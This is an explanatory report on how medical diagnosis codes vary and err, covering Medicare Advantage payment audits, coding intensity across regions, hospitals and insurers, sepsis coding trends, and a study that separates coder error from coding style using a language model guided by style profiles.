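| Net overpayment | $500 | $3,000 |

The chart and the codes are the same in both columns. Under the new rule, the total error is smaller but the plan appears to have been overpaid by six times as much. The national figures changed in a similar way. In fiscal 2021 overpayments were about twice as large as underpayments, and in fiscal 2025 they were nearly ten times as large. Most of that imbalance appeared when the rule changed, so the recent figures alone could mislead readers into thinking that almost all coding errors favor the plans.

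The rule does not explain everything in the table. Overpayments also fell in fiscal 2022, from 6.73 to 4.93 percent, so underpayments can account for at most 3.06 points of the 4.86-point drop in the total. GAO notes that CMS changed its method over these years. GAO considers the results comparable only from fiscal 2023, while CMS treats them as comparable from fiscal 2022 in its own document. Either way, the jump in overpayments between 2020 and 2021 is not good evidence that plans had started to code much worse.

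The new rule is defensible, because a plan that never reported a member's lung disease never asked to be paid for it, and an agency trying to protect public money may not care about the omission. But a missing code is as much an error as an unsupported one to a researcher who wants to know which members have lung disease, or to a developer training a model to detect it, and the payment measure has largely stopped counting missing codes.

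### Random samples and suspicious ones

CMS's national estimate depends on a sample that represents all payments. An auditor who wants to recover money, such as the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, has reason to look where errors are likely instead. Such an auditor could pull the charts of members whose only stroke code comes from an office visit, with no hospital stay around the same time. Most people with a new stroke go to a hospital, so many of these codes probably record an old stroke as a new one.

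Audits like this can produce very high error rates. Suppose a plan has submitted 100,000 diagnoses, of which 6,000 are unsupported. A computer search flags 1,000 that look suspicious, and auditors find that 850 of those are unsupported, an error rate of 85 percent. The rate for the whole plan is still 6 percent, and the rate among the 99,000 diagnoses that the search did not flag is about 5.2 percent. All three figures are correct, but anyone who applied the 85 percent to the whole plan would expect 85,000 unsupported diagnoses instead of 6,000.

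A high error rate in a targeted audit mostly shows that the auditors found the errors they were looking for. It can be useful evidence that a particular kind of code, such as a stroke code from an office visit, is a bad label, but it doesn't measure how common bad labels are overall.

Targeted audits also miss omissions because they start with submitted codes. In the earlier example of high potassium, an auditor who pulled coder A's 6 coded charts would report an error rate of zero, even though coder A did not code the condition for 34 other patients.

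### From a sample to a bill

CMS's main tool for getting money back from particular plans is a separate program called risk adjustment data validation (RADV). Its auditors also compare diagnoses with medical records. They can check only a fraction of a large plan's members, so the amount a plan owes depends on whether CMS may extrapolate from those members to the rest.

Suppose a plan has 50,000 members, and auditors find an average overpayment of $200 in a random sample of 200. The plan owes $40,000 for the sample alone, or $10 million if the auditors extrapolate the average to all members. The larger figure is much less certain. If the overpayments in the sample have a standard deviation of $1,000, the 95 percent margin of error on the average is about 1.96 × 1,000 / √200, or $139, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 million to $17 million.

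CMS proposed in 2018 to extrapolate from these audits and made the rule final in February 2023, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*. The insurer Humana sued that September. In September 2025 a federal judge in Texas threw out the rule because it departed too far from what CMS had proposed. The judge did not decide whether extrapolation itself is legal, according to the actuarial firm Milliman.

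The case also raised a harder question about what counts as an error. CMS sets the plans' rates using data from traditional Medicare, which nobody has audited in the same way. The "fee-for-service adjuster" made an allowance for this, but the 2023 rule removed it. Humana and other insurers argued that without the adjuster, CMS would hold their codes to a stricter standard than the codes used to set their rates.

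Suppose 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a diabetes code, but only 90 of them have diabetes, and each of those 90 costs an extra $3,000 a year. Their extra costs total $270,000, or $2,700 per code, so Medicare pays private plans $2,700 for each diabetes code. A private plan that also has 100 diabetes codes and 90 members with diabetes receives $270,000, exactly the extra cost of those members. If auditors take back the payments for the 10 unsupported codes, the plan keeps $243,000, which is $27,000 less than those members' extra cost.

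This argument has limits. If only 80 of the plan's 100 coded members have diabetes, they cost $240,000, and the plan has received $30,000 too much. An audit with no allowance would take back 20 × $2,700 = $54,000. The right amount to take back is between nothing and the full sum, and it depends on how many codes in traditional Medicare are unsupported. Auditors can't learn that from the plan's charts. Developers who train a model on routine codes and then score it against audited ones face a similar problem.

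### The backlog and the 2026 proposal

RADV audits are years behind. CMS began auditing payments for 2018 only in November 2024. In May 2025 it said it would finish the audits for 2018 through 2024 by early 2026. According to GAO, CMS then missed its start date for the audits of 2020 onward, partly because of a government shutdown and partly because it had no detailed plan. EY (2026) reported that CMS told plans in January 2026 that it still intended to acquire AI-powered technology for the work. The last of the audits, for 2022 payments, will not begin until January 2027 under the schedule that GAO cites.

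The delay may itself create errors. Insurers' representatives told GAO that old records can be hard to obtain because doctors have moved, merged their practices or closed them. When a plan can't produce a chart, the auditor has nothing to support the code. A diagnosis that would have passed in 2021 could fail in 2027, even though the patient's history and the code haven't changed. The insurers have an interest in making this argument, but it follows from the way the audits work.

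On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed changes to the audits that it estimates would recover an average of about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That is less than half of the $21.43 billion in overpayments CMS estimated for 2023. The changes are part of a larger package that would also require plans to report providers they suspect of fraud. CMS says the whole package would save $90 billion over ten years, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*. The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027.

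## Why do institutions code similar patients differently?

Two hospitals that would code the same patient differently can both pass an audit that compares each hospital's codes with its own charts. One may list more diagnoses because its coders record more of what the charts contain, because its doctors order more tests and find more disease, because the extra diagnoses bring in more money, or because its patients are sicker.

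Coding intensity means how many diagnoses an institution records, and how severe they are, for patients of comparable health. It is hard to measure because the easiest way to judge patients' health is to look at their codes. Researchers therefore look for situations where the doctors, the prices or the insurer changed but the patients' health probably did not.

### Local conventions and workload

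Fifty-nine coders coded the records of 422,618 stays at the four major hospitals in Calgary, Canada, between April 2002 and March 2007. *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* (Hennessy, Quan and colleagues, 2010) counted the diagnoses on each record.

| Fiscal year | Records coded | Mean diagnoses per record |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 69,613 | 5.2 |
| 2003 | 72,783 | 4.7 |
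| 2004 | 77,643 | 4.1 |
| 2005 | 99,737 | 3.8 |
| 2006 | 102,842 | 3.9 |

Diagnoses per record fell by a quarter while the number of records rose by 48 percent, but most of the fall came before most of the increase in records. By 2004 the average had dropped from 5.2 to 4.1, although coders were handling only 12 percent more records. The number of records then rose 28 percent in a single year, and the average fell only to 3.8. Busier coders may have spent less time on each chart and left out minor conditions, but the timing suggests that workload doesn't explain most of the fall.

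Other signs of overwork are missing too. The average number of diagnoses barely changed with the seasons, even at the end of the fiscal year in March. The coders with the largest caseloads listed about as many diagnoses as the rest (4.2 versus 4.3). But managers sometimes reported staff shortages, so workload may still have played some part.

The managers also thought that coders had become less likely to record "type 3" diagnoses, which don't qualify as comorbidities and may not have needed treatment. If so, a patient's old, inactive condition could appear in the 2002 data and be missing in 2006 because the convention changed. But Hennessy and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have become less severely ill, or the doctors' notes less detailed, and their data can't rule out either possibility.

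The hospital that took the most complex cases also averaged more diagnoses per record, 5.0 against 3.8 or 3.9 at the other three. The gap remained among patients with the same main diagnosis, such as diabetes with complications (9.5 against 7.0). For healthy conditions such as an ordinary birth, though, that hospital listed slightly fewer diagnoses than the others (1.1 against 1.6). A general habit of coding more would probably have raised those counts too, so sicker patients are the likelier explanation.

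Two nurses also reread 1,292 of the charts for 32 conditions. Their agreement with the coders did not vary consistently with the hospital or with the coder's caseload or hours. Hennessy and colleagues conclude that these coder characteristics don't affect validity. But Calgary's coders may be unusually consistent because most have two years of college training, and they share a manager and rotate between hospitals.

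*Modeling Coding Intensity of Procedures* provides somewhat better evidence of local habits. It covers 313,477 American patients who had a hip or knee replaced, and compares how many procedures each hospital coded with the number expected for its patients. These patients all had similar operations, which removes much of the variation in illness. After adjustments for patient and hospital characteristics, some hospitals were still far above or below the expected number.

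But the adjustment can only use what someone recorded. If one hospital's staff record obesity more readily than another's, its patients look sicker, and adjusting for obesity may make some of its extra coding look justified. Observing the same people in more than one place helps separate differences between patients from differences between places.

### How hard doctors look for disease

Some Medicare patients move to another part of the country, where new doctors examine them. Song, Skinner and colleagues followed 51,914 people in traditional Medicare for two years before they moved and three years after (*Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, 2010).

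They first divided the country's 306 hospital regions into five groups by how intensively doctors practiced. They measured intensity by spending on hospital and physician services for patients in the last six months of life, adjusted for age, sex, race and local prices. Earlier work had linked differences in this spending to how physicians practiced, not to how ill patients were or what care they wanted.

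The researchers then compared people who started in the same group of regions but moved to different ones. They reasoned that few people know how intensively doctors practice in their new region, so those who moved to high-intensity regions should have been about as healthy as those who moved to low-intensity regions. The results for people who started in the second-lowest group were typical.

| Moved to a region with | Risk score before the move | Increase in diagnoses | Increase in laboratory tests |
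|---|---|---|---|
| Lower intensity | 1.05 | 52.7% | 6.0% |
| Similar intensity | 1.08 | 62.6% | 36.4% |
| Higher intensity | 1.00 | 91.3% | 59.0% |

The study counted diagnoses of nine serious chronic conditions. A condition counted only if it appeared on a hospital record or on two physician claims at least a week apart, which excludes many diagnoses that a doctor was only considering. Everyone's number of diagnosed conditions rose with age, but it rose most among people whose new doctors practiced more intensively, even though those people had looked slightly healthier before they moved.

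Across all the groups, each step up in intensity added 5.9 percent to a person's risk score. By the end of the study, people who had moved to the most intensive regions had scores 19 percent higher than those who had moved to the least intensive.

Hidden differences in health could still explain some of this. Among people who started in the most intensive regions, those who moved to another such region already had higher scores than those who moved to a less intensive one (1.28 against 1.15). In the other groups the starting scores were closer. Death rates are a useful check because they don't depend on coding. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the relative risk of death in the first year was 0.94 both for people who moved to higher-intensity regions and for those who moved to lower-intensity ones. If the first group had really been 19 percent sicker, more of them would probably have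 died.

Song and colleagues think at least some of the extra diagnoses were real diseases that more testing had uncovered. A person can have kidney disease for years without knowing it, and if their doctor never orders the blood test, the coder has nothing to record. The patient's record then lacks the code, just as a healthy person's does, so a missing code is much weaker evidence of health in regions where doctors test less.

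*Adjusting Risk Adjustment* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2017) used patients who moved between regions to estimate how much of the regional difference in measured health comes from doctors. It compared patients' measured health shortly before and after they moved. Suppose the average risk score is 1.0 in one region and 1.2 in another, and when people move from the first to the second, their scores rise by 0.1. Their health is unlikely to have worsened that much so quickly, so doctors' practices would account for about half of the gap.

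Finkelstein and colleagues also found a figure of half for the country as a whole. Some people move because they are ill, perhaps to live near their children, but this would distort the result only if they tended to choose regions with different diagnostic practices.

Adjusting for how intensively doctors diagnose can change a place's risk scores substantially. Raw scores make patients in McAllen, Texas, look 25 percent sicker than patients in El Paso, but the adjusted gap is 15 percent. The largest adjustments were a 13 percent decrease for Miami and a 10 percent increase for St. Paul, Minnesota. Doctors also tended to diagnose more intensively where people really were sicker, so the raw scores exaggerated a real difference in health.

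These estimates separate the effect of the patient from the effect of place, but they don't fully separate how clinicians examine patients from how they record diagnoses. Finkelstein and colleagues use "diagnostic intensity" for both making diagnoses and writing them down. Laboratory tests rose among the patients who moved in Song's study, which shows that examination accounts for at least part of the effect of place.

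Regional practice can also distort comparisons of hospitals. Suppose two hospitals have equally sick patients and the same death rate, but doctors in one hospital's region record more disease. An analyst who adjusts for recorded diagnoses would conclude that that hospital did better than expected. Song and colleagues calculate that a 19 percent increase in risk scores would make the adjusted one-year death rate look 15 percent lower.

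### What happens when the price changes

Most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare don't depend on the diagnosis, so payment for codes is unlikely to explain most of the regional differences. But Medicare pays hospitals more for some diagnoses than for others, and in 1988 it changed those payments for reasons unrelated to changes in patients' health.

At the time, many DRGs came in pairs, one for patients with complications and one for those without. Older patients went into the higher-paying group even if they had no complications. Analysts found that uncomplicated cases cost about the same at any age, so Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. On average, the price rose 11 percent for the groups with complications and fell 6 percent for those without, according to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, a summary from the National Bureau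 of Economic Research.

Those modest changes could greatly strengthen the incentive to record a complication. If a pair had paid $4,000 with complications and $3,000 without, the average changes would have brought the prices to $4,440 and $2,820, raising the difference from $1,000 to $1,620.

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found that hospitals responded to price changes mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. A general decline in patients' health would not explain why the shift was concentrated in those codes. Hospitals did not admit noticeably more patients with the affected diagnoses or treat them more intensively, so the change was mostly in the records. The recoding brought hospitals an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year in extra payments, and for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly.

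Dafny calls this upcoding. But some of the added complications may have been real, and hospitals may not have bothered to record them when doing so brought in less money. Hospital payment data can show that prices affected how hospitals coded patients, but not whether the old or new code described the patient better.

### Private plans and traditional Medicare

Risk adjustment gives private Medicare plans an even more direct reason to record diagnoses. Comparing their members' diagnoses with those of people in traditional Medicare doesn't show how much this affects coding, because people choose their coverage. If healthier people prefer private plans, heavy coding can go unnoticed.

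In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided this problem by looking at everyone in a local market together. For example, a county might have 1,000 people on Medicare whose average risk score would be 1.00 if they all had traditional coverage. Then 400 of the healthier ones might join private plans, which record enough extra diagnoses to raise their scores by 10 percent.

| | Private plans | Traditional Medicare | Whole county |
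|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Average score under traditional coding | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Average score as recorded | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1.03 |

The private plans' extra coding shows up in the last column. Comparing the first two columns makes their coding look modest, because their members' scores are so much lower. Switching coverage doesn't change people's health, so switching alone can't change the county's average. If the average rises as more people join private plans, the plans are probably recording more diagnoses.

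Geruso and Layton estimate that people in private plans have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. Their estimate assumes that a county's health doesn't worsen as private enrollment grows. They also found more intense coding where insurers and medical practices were more closely integrated. That fits the payment explanation, because insurers receive the money but usually need doctors to record the diagnoses.

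### Sepsis: two trends from the same hospitals

Outside these natural experiments, the causes are usually hard to separate. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example. It has no single definitive test, doctors have become more alert to it, and hospitals have a financial reason to record it.

In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) measured the frequency of sepsis in two ways. They counted patients with sepsis codes in billing data, and they searched electronic health records for clinical signs, such as blood cultures and antibiotic treatment combined with evidence of failing organs. Between 2009 and 2014, sepsis rose by 10.3 percent a year according to the codes. According to the clinical signs, it rose by only 0.6 percent a year, and that increase was not statistically significant.

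The two methods also gave different trends in the hospital death rate for sepsis patients, which fell by 7.0 percent a year in the billing data and by 3.3 percent a year under the clinical criteria. Changes in who gets the code can lower this rate on their own. If 30 of 100 coded patients die, the death rate is 30 percent. If coders then start including 50 milder patients, 5 of whom die, the rate falls to 35 out of 150, or about 23 percent, even though no one's treatment has improved.

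The clinical criteria also miss cases. They caught about 70 percent of the sepsis cases that researchers identified by reviewing medical records, while the codes caught about 32 percent. The criteria also depend on doctors ordering blood cultures and other tests, so they could miss patients whom doctors examined less thoroughly. But they don't depend on whether anyone wrote "sepsis" in the chart, which is a big advantage for measuring a trend.

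The study can't show how much of the rise in codes came from payment. The Hospitalist quotes Rhee and colleagues citing several reasons to doubt the trends in billing data, including growing clinical awareness and changes in diagnosis and coding practices. Whatever the cause, the change would be a problem for a developer who used the codes as labels, because a patient with the same illness was more likely to have the label in 2014 than in 2009.

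### MedPAC's estimate and the insurers' objections

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay 14 percent more for members of private plans in 2026 than it would if they had traditional coverage. The extra spending comes to $76 billion, down from $84 billion in 2025, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Privatized Medicare Advantage nets $76 billion in overpayments as health gets worse* (2026).

Coding intensity accounts for only part of that total. MedPAC also counts the extra money plans receive because they attract people who cost less than others with the same risk score. The 14 percent therefore isn't directly comparable to Geruso and Layton's 6 to 16 percent, which covers only risk scores.

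Insurers dispute the comparison with traditional Medicare. They argue that its doctors have little reason to record every condition, so its codes make patients look healthier than they are. They say private plans keep more complete records and help members get treatment earlier. The dispute continued in September 2026, when MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the estimates at an insurance industry event (Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

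The insurers have a point about incomplete records, but a plan can be overpaid even if every diagnosis it adds is correct. Suppose 240 of 1,000 people in traditional Medicare have diabetes and each costs an extra $3,000 a year. Doctors record the disease in only 200. The other 40 are among the 800 people without a diabetes code and raise that group's average cost by $150. Medicare would calculate that a diabetes code is worth $2,850, the difference between the two groups' average costs.

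Now suppose a private plan has an identical group of 1,000 members and correctly records all 240 diabetes cases, including the 40 that traditional Medicare misses. The basic payment for each member already includes part of the cost of unrecorded diabetes, and the plan also collects $2,850 for each of the 40 extra codes. It therefore receives $114,000 more than its members cost, even though its codes are better labels for diabetes than traditional Medicare's, which miss one case in six.

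Some extra diagnoses are improper. Parduhn's *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (2026) describes audits in which federal investigators found almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years. But we can't tell what share of a plan's extra codes is correct just from evidence that it codes more intensively.

The law requires CMS to cut private plans' risk scores by at least 5.9 percent to offset their heavier coding. CMS is keeping to that minimum for 2027, according to Becker's Payer's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. The cut is the same for every plan, so it penalizes those that code lightly. A plan whose coding raises its scores by 2 percent would end up about 4 percent below what traditional Medicare's coding would produce, while one whose coding raises them by 20 percent would still be about 13 percent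 above.

CMS has also changed the formula that turns diagnoses into risk scores, removing several diagnoses that some plans record much more often than others. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, applied the old and new formulas to the same 2021 data. The new formula produced scores 5.8 percent lower on average, but the difference varied substantially among insurers. According to Patil and Graham, in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*, MedPAC reported in January 2026 that the new formula had reduced coding intensity.

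### Diagnoses that insurers add from old charts

A plan's staff can read members' medical records after doctors submit claims and look for conditions the claims left out. Many insurers hire outside companies or use AI for these chart reviews.

Suppose a doctor treats a man's sore knee and submits a claim for the knee alone. Months later, a reviewer working for the insurer finds heart failure mentioned in the man's records and sends that diagnosis to CMS. If the submission doesn't identify a visit the diagnosis came from, CMS calls the chart review "unlinked." The man may well have heart failure, but the submission doesn't show that anyone examined or treated him for it that year.

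Insurers almost always used chart reviews to add diagnoses rather than remove mistaken ones, according to a 2019 study by the health department's inspector general that Patil and Graham describe. The inspector general estimated that unlinked reviews led to $2.7 billion in potential overpayments in 2017. In 2022, nearly 58 percent of private Medicare contracts submitted unlinked reviews.

On January 26, 2026, CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews when it calculates risk scores. It adopted the change on April 6, with an exception for people who switch insurers. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the change will lower payments by 1.53 percent in 2027, and that it would have lowered them by 1.78 percent without the exception.

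A new insurer may have no claim from the visit where a doctor made the diagnosis, because the previous insurer paid for that visit. CMS will therefore check whether the member's plan on the date of the visit had a different parent company from the plan submitting the diagnosis. Switching between plans owned by the same company doesn't qualify.

CMS later postponed the start. Under a July 9 CMS memo, *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (2026), payments for January through June 2027 will still include the unlinked diagnoses. CMS will drop them from its midyear calculation, which determines payments from July onward. In July it will correct the payments for the first half of the year, so the delay mostly affects the timing of plans' losses rather than the amount.

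CMS expects the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by an average of 2.50 percent in 2027, more than the exclusion will lower them. Overall payments to private plans will go up by 2.48 percent, or more than $13 billion, before counting that trend.

Plans can still submit unlinked diagnoses, but they will have less reason to search for them. The number of members with recorded heart failure may therefore fall even if just as many have the disease. Under the new rule, CMS will exclude correct diagnoses if they come from unlinked reviews, and it will still count wrong ones from eligible visits.

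## How much coder disagreement is error, and how much is style?

Patients, doctors and payment rules differ between hospitals, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation in coding comes from the coders. Having two sets of coders work from the same notes removes those other causes. Shing and colleagues at Amazon made this comparison in September 2026 and tried to separate coders' errors from their coding style.

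Coding style is a coder's or site's consistent policy on what to code and how much documentation to require. One clinic may code only the problem that brought the patient in, while another codes everything the doctor mentions. An error is a code the note doesn't support or a missing code that the rules require. Better training should reduce errors, but two well-trained coders with different styles will keep disagreeing. A developer who treats one coder's list as correct is also choosing that coder's style, perhaps without noticing.

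### Two sets of codes for 110 notes

The notes come from ACI-Bench, a public collection of visits with fictional patients. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) explain in *ACI-BENCH* that medical experts scripted some of the visits, while a doctor and a volunteer acted out the rest. A company had first used the material for marketing demonstrations. Because there are no real patients to check the codes against, the comparison can measure only reliability, not validity.

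The notes are also tidier than real ones. Yim's team deleted many statements that had no basis in the conversation, sometimes including the doctor's reason for ordering a test. A coder who can't see that reason may have to guess a little more.

The first set of codes, ACI-Y, comes from Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*. Two experts coded each note, and arbitration settled their differences. The second set, ACI-M, comes from Das Baksi, Soba and colleagues (2025), in *MedCodER*, who relied on one coder with more than 20 years of experience. Shing and colleagues are therefore comparing an arbitrated consensus with largely one person's judgment, although they describe two "teams."

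The two sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 73 percent. Each set has only about two codes per note, so a single difference lowers a note's similarity a lot. If both sets give a note two codes and share one, the similarity is 1/3. An average of 73 percent therefore suggests that the codes were identical for many notes.

Two clinical coders then audited every code in both sets and marked it defensible or not.

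| | ACI-Y | ACI-M |
|---|---|---|
| All codes | 225 | 228 |
| Defensible | 202 (89.8%) | 197 (86.4%) |
| Not defensible | 23 | 31 |

Removing the 54 rejected codes raised the average similarity between the two sets from 73 to 77 percent, closing about 15 percent of the gap to full agreement. Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining 23 points to style.

### What the audit leaves open

Some of the remaining 23 points could still come from errors, because deleting a wrong code doesn't replace it with the right one. Suppose a patient has asthma and pain in the left knee. Coder A records both correctly, but coder B records asthma and pain in the right knee. They share one of three codes, so their similarity is 1/3. If an auditor deletes B's wrong code, the similarity rises only to 1/2, because B's list now has no knee code. If B had coded the correct knee, the similarity would have been 1.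 Deleting the error therefore closes only a quarter of the gap it caused, and the rest would be counted as style.

The auditors also judged only the codes they were given, so they couldn't catch omissions. If coder A records a condition that the rules require and coder B overlooks it, the difference would also look like style.

Similarity may also have risen so little because some of the rejected codes were in both sets, so removing them took away agreements as well as errors. In a rough calculation that treats the 110 notes as one list, 73 percent similarity means the sets shared about 191 codes and differed on about 71. If all 54 rejected codes had been among those 71, removing them would have raised similarity to about 92 percent. For similarity to reach only 77 percent, the two sets must have had about 17 of the rejected codes in common.

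By this estimate, the auditors rejected about 20 of the 71 codes on which the sets differed. If the auditors were right, error accounts for more than a quarter of the differences rather than 15 percent, and omissions would raise that share.

The auditors may have been wrong. "Defensible" is a fairly lenient standard, since a code can meet it without being the best choice. The auditors saw both lists side by side and had to give a reason only for rejecting a code, which made approval easier. Shing and colleagues don't report how often the two auditors agreed with each other. Expert coders often disagree, as in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, so a different pair might have accepted different codes.

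Yuan and colleagues had earlier treated the difference between the same two datasets as a difference in quality. They called the ACI-M annotations "less consistent" and reported that outside clinical experts gave higher ratings to the team's own annotations. Shing was a lead author of both papers. The audit found a slightly higher share of defensible codes in ACI-Y, but with fewer than 230 codes in each set, the 3.4-point gap could easily be chance.

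### One note with no codes in common

Some of the disagreements look like differences in style. One note describes a patient with constipation, and the two sets have entirely different codes for it.

| First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|
| K59.09, other constipation | K59.00, constipation, unspecified |
| Z28.310, unvaccinated for COVID-19 | G82.50, quadriplegia, unspecified |

An auditor judged all four codes defensible. Yet the two lists have a Jaccard similarity of zero, and a model that reproduced one list perfectly would get an F1 of zero against the other.

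The constipation codes differ only in detail, like the two chest pain codes in the Canadian study. But in principle, the wording of the note should determine which code a coder chooses. Under the official guidelines, "other" is for a type of constipation that the note specifies but that has no code of its own, and "unspecified" is for a note with too little detail.

The second row is more troubling. Even if the vaccination code is defensible, it doesn't justify leaving out quadriplegia. The first coder may have had a policy of ignoring conditions that weren't the focus of the visit, or may have missed the quadriplegia. Either way, a researcher who used that coder's list to find people with quadriplegia would not find this patient.

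### How to describe a style to a language model

Shing and colleagues express their idea as a conditional probability:

p(code | note, ψ)

This is the chance that a coder assigns a code, given the note and the coder's style, ψ. The guidelines limit which codes are possible, and style affects which of those the coder chooses.

Suppose 60 percent of clinics always add a code for an unvaccinated patient and 40 percent never do. A model given only the note can do no better than assign the code a 60 percent probability. If it always adds the code, it will be wrong at 40 percent of clinics, however well it interprets the note. A model also given the clinic's policy could be right every time.

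A coder's real style is too complicated to write down in full, so the researchers approximate it with ten dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. Six of the dimensions concern diagnoses.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem scope | Chief complaint only | Every documented problem |
| Inference | Only conditions the note names | Conditions inferred from tests, drugs and context |
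| Administrative codes | None | All that apply |
| Specificity | Always unspecified | As specific as the coder can infer |
| Active management | Only if treatment changed | Any documented condition |
| Other illnesses | Only those central to the visit | All that the note mentions |

The other four concern procedures: how much evidence a procedure code needs, how high a level to bill for an office visit, how freely to add modifiers to a code, and how many diagnoses to link to each procedure.

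In another ACI-Bench note, a 62-year-old man comes in short of breath. His doctor starts a new drug for worsening heart failure, orders a test for his diabetes, refers him to a psychiatrist for depression and leaves his reflux medication alone. A coder with a problem scope of 1 would record only the heart failure. A coder with a score of 3 would record the chief complaint and any problem the doctor actively addressed, which adds the diabetes and depression. A coder with a score of 5 would also record the reflux.

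To estimate a site's profile, a language model reads 50 to 150 notes and the codes the site's coders assigned. It scores each note on the dimensions that apply, and the researchers average the scores and round them to whole numbers. They then add a paragraph of plain instructions for each score to the prompt, before the note to be coded. The model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, needs no further training.

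Coding at the high end of the scale sometimes breaks the rules, which generally leave it to the doctor to interpret laboratory results. Shing and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences come close to the limits of compliance, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor called only probable. Four of their five datasets are from outpatient care, where the rules forbid this. So the rubric measures some habits that an auditor would call errors.

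### What the profiles did to the scores

The researchers tested the method on five datasets. CONV (summaries of outpatient conversations) and EHR (ordinary outpatient notes from several hospitals) are internal Amazon datasets. ACI-Y and ACI-M are the two sets of codes for the ACI-Bench notes. MIMIC-IV, a public research database, provided discharge summaries from hospital stays.

The model coded each dataset's notes with no style instructions, with the dataset's own profile, and with two extreme profiles, one with every score set to 1 and the other with every score set to 5. The figures are F1 scores for diagnosis codes, out of 100.

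| Dataset | No style | Matched profile | All 1s | All 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONV | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| EHR | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
| ACI-Y | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| ACI-M | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| MIMIC-IV | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

A matched profile raised F1 by 15 to 26 points on the four outpatient datasets but lowered it slightly on MIMIC-IV. Across all the test notes, average F1 rose from 41.8 to 56.2.

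Three other coding methods also improved with style instructions. A more carefully written prompt went from 49.5 to 56.2, and two published methods went from 39.0 to 52.1 and from 42.5 to 53.7. (The paper's text gives larger gains for the published methods, 18.1 and 16.0 points, but those match the outpatient datasets alone.) The gap between the best and worst of the four methods was 10.5 points without style instructions and 4.1 points with them. A developer who compared the methods in the usual way, without the instructions, would have overestimated how much they differed in coding ability.

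Profiles helped much less with procedure codes, which only CONV and EHR include. F1 rose from 60.2 to 65.6 on CONV but fell from 59.9 to 58.3 on EHR. Shing and colleagues suspect that these two sources don't differ much in how they code procedures.

### Style, or just fewer codes?

The gains on diagnoses are large, but they don't show that style explains why the two ACI sets disagree. The sets' average profiles differ by no more than half a point on any of the six diagnosis dimensions. Shing and colleagues take this as a sign that the rubric misses some aspects of style, which may be true. But these nearly identical profiles raised F1 by about 20 points against both sets, so most of that gain must come from something the two sets share and the model's default output lacked.

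The size of the original gap supports this. An average Jaccard similarity of 73 percent corresponds to an F1 between 73 and 84, depending on how the disagreements are spread across notes. Without a profile, the model scored only 47.7 and 45.8, so it was much further from either set of human codes than they were from each other. Its main problem therefore can't have been that it followed one coder's style and was scored against another's.

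The simplest explanation is that the model lists too many codes. Yuan and colleagues found that the models they examined "tend to overcode." When Das Baksi and colleagues gave a language model a simple prompt on ACI-Bench notes, its recall was 0.52 and its precision 0.32, so it produced about 1.6 codes for every code in the reference set (recall divided by precision). *Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach* (2023) describes the same tendency in GPT-4. These models are older than Opus 4.8, which may behave differently.

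Extra codes lower F1 quickly when the reference list is short. If the reference has two codes and the model lists six, including both of the right ones, precision is 2/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. If an instruction to be brief then makes the model drop three of the wrong codes, F1 rises to 0.8, even though the model has learned nothing about which conditions the site prefers to code.

The EHR results fit this explanation well. The all-1s profile, in effect an instruction to code as little as possible, raised F1 from 28.8 to 51.1. The matched profile raised it to 55.2, so the all-1s profile achieved 84 percent of that gain. The two profiles were similar because the EHR coders coded very little, with an average problem scope of 1.4 and a score of 1.0 for other illnesses.

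Minimal coding achieved less of the matched profile's gain elsewhere, with 43 percent on ACI-M and 14 percent on ACI-Y, and it lowered the score on CONV. But a model that codes only the chief complaint will often list too few codes, so the number of codes could still account for much of the gain. A better test would tell the model to expect about two codes per note and nothing else about style. If that brought F1 close to the matched score, the profile's other details would be adding little.

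The more carefully written prompt, which contained no site's profile, raised the average from 41.8 to 49.5, just over half the gain that the matched profiles gave the basic prompt. It achieved 12.5 points of the matched profile's 14.6-point gain on CONV, but only 9.7 of 26.4 on EHR. Good general instructions can evidently replace much of a profile where coders follow common habits, but much less where they assign unusually few codes.

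The number of codes a coder records is part of their style, and it varies between hospitals, sometimes for financial reasons. The gains therefore still count, even though they come partly from the length of the list. But correcting a language model's tendency to list too many codes is different from finding out why two competent people chose different ones.

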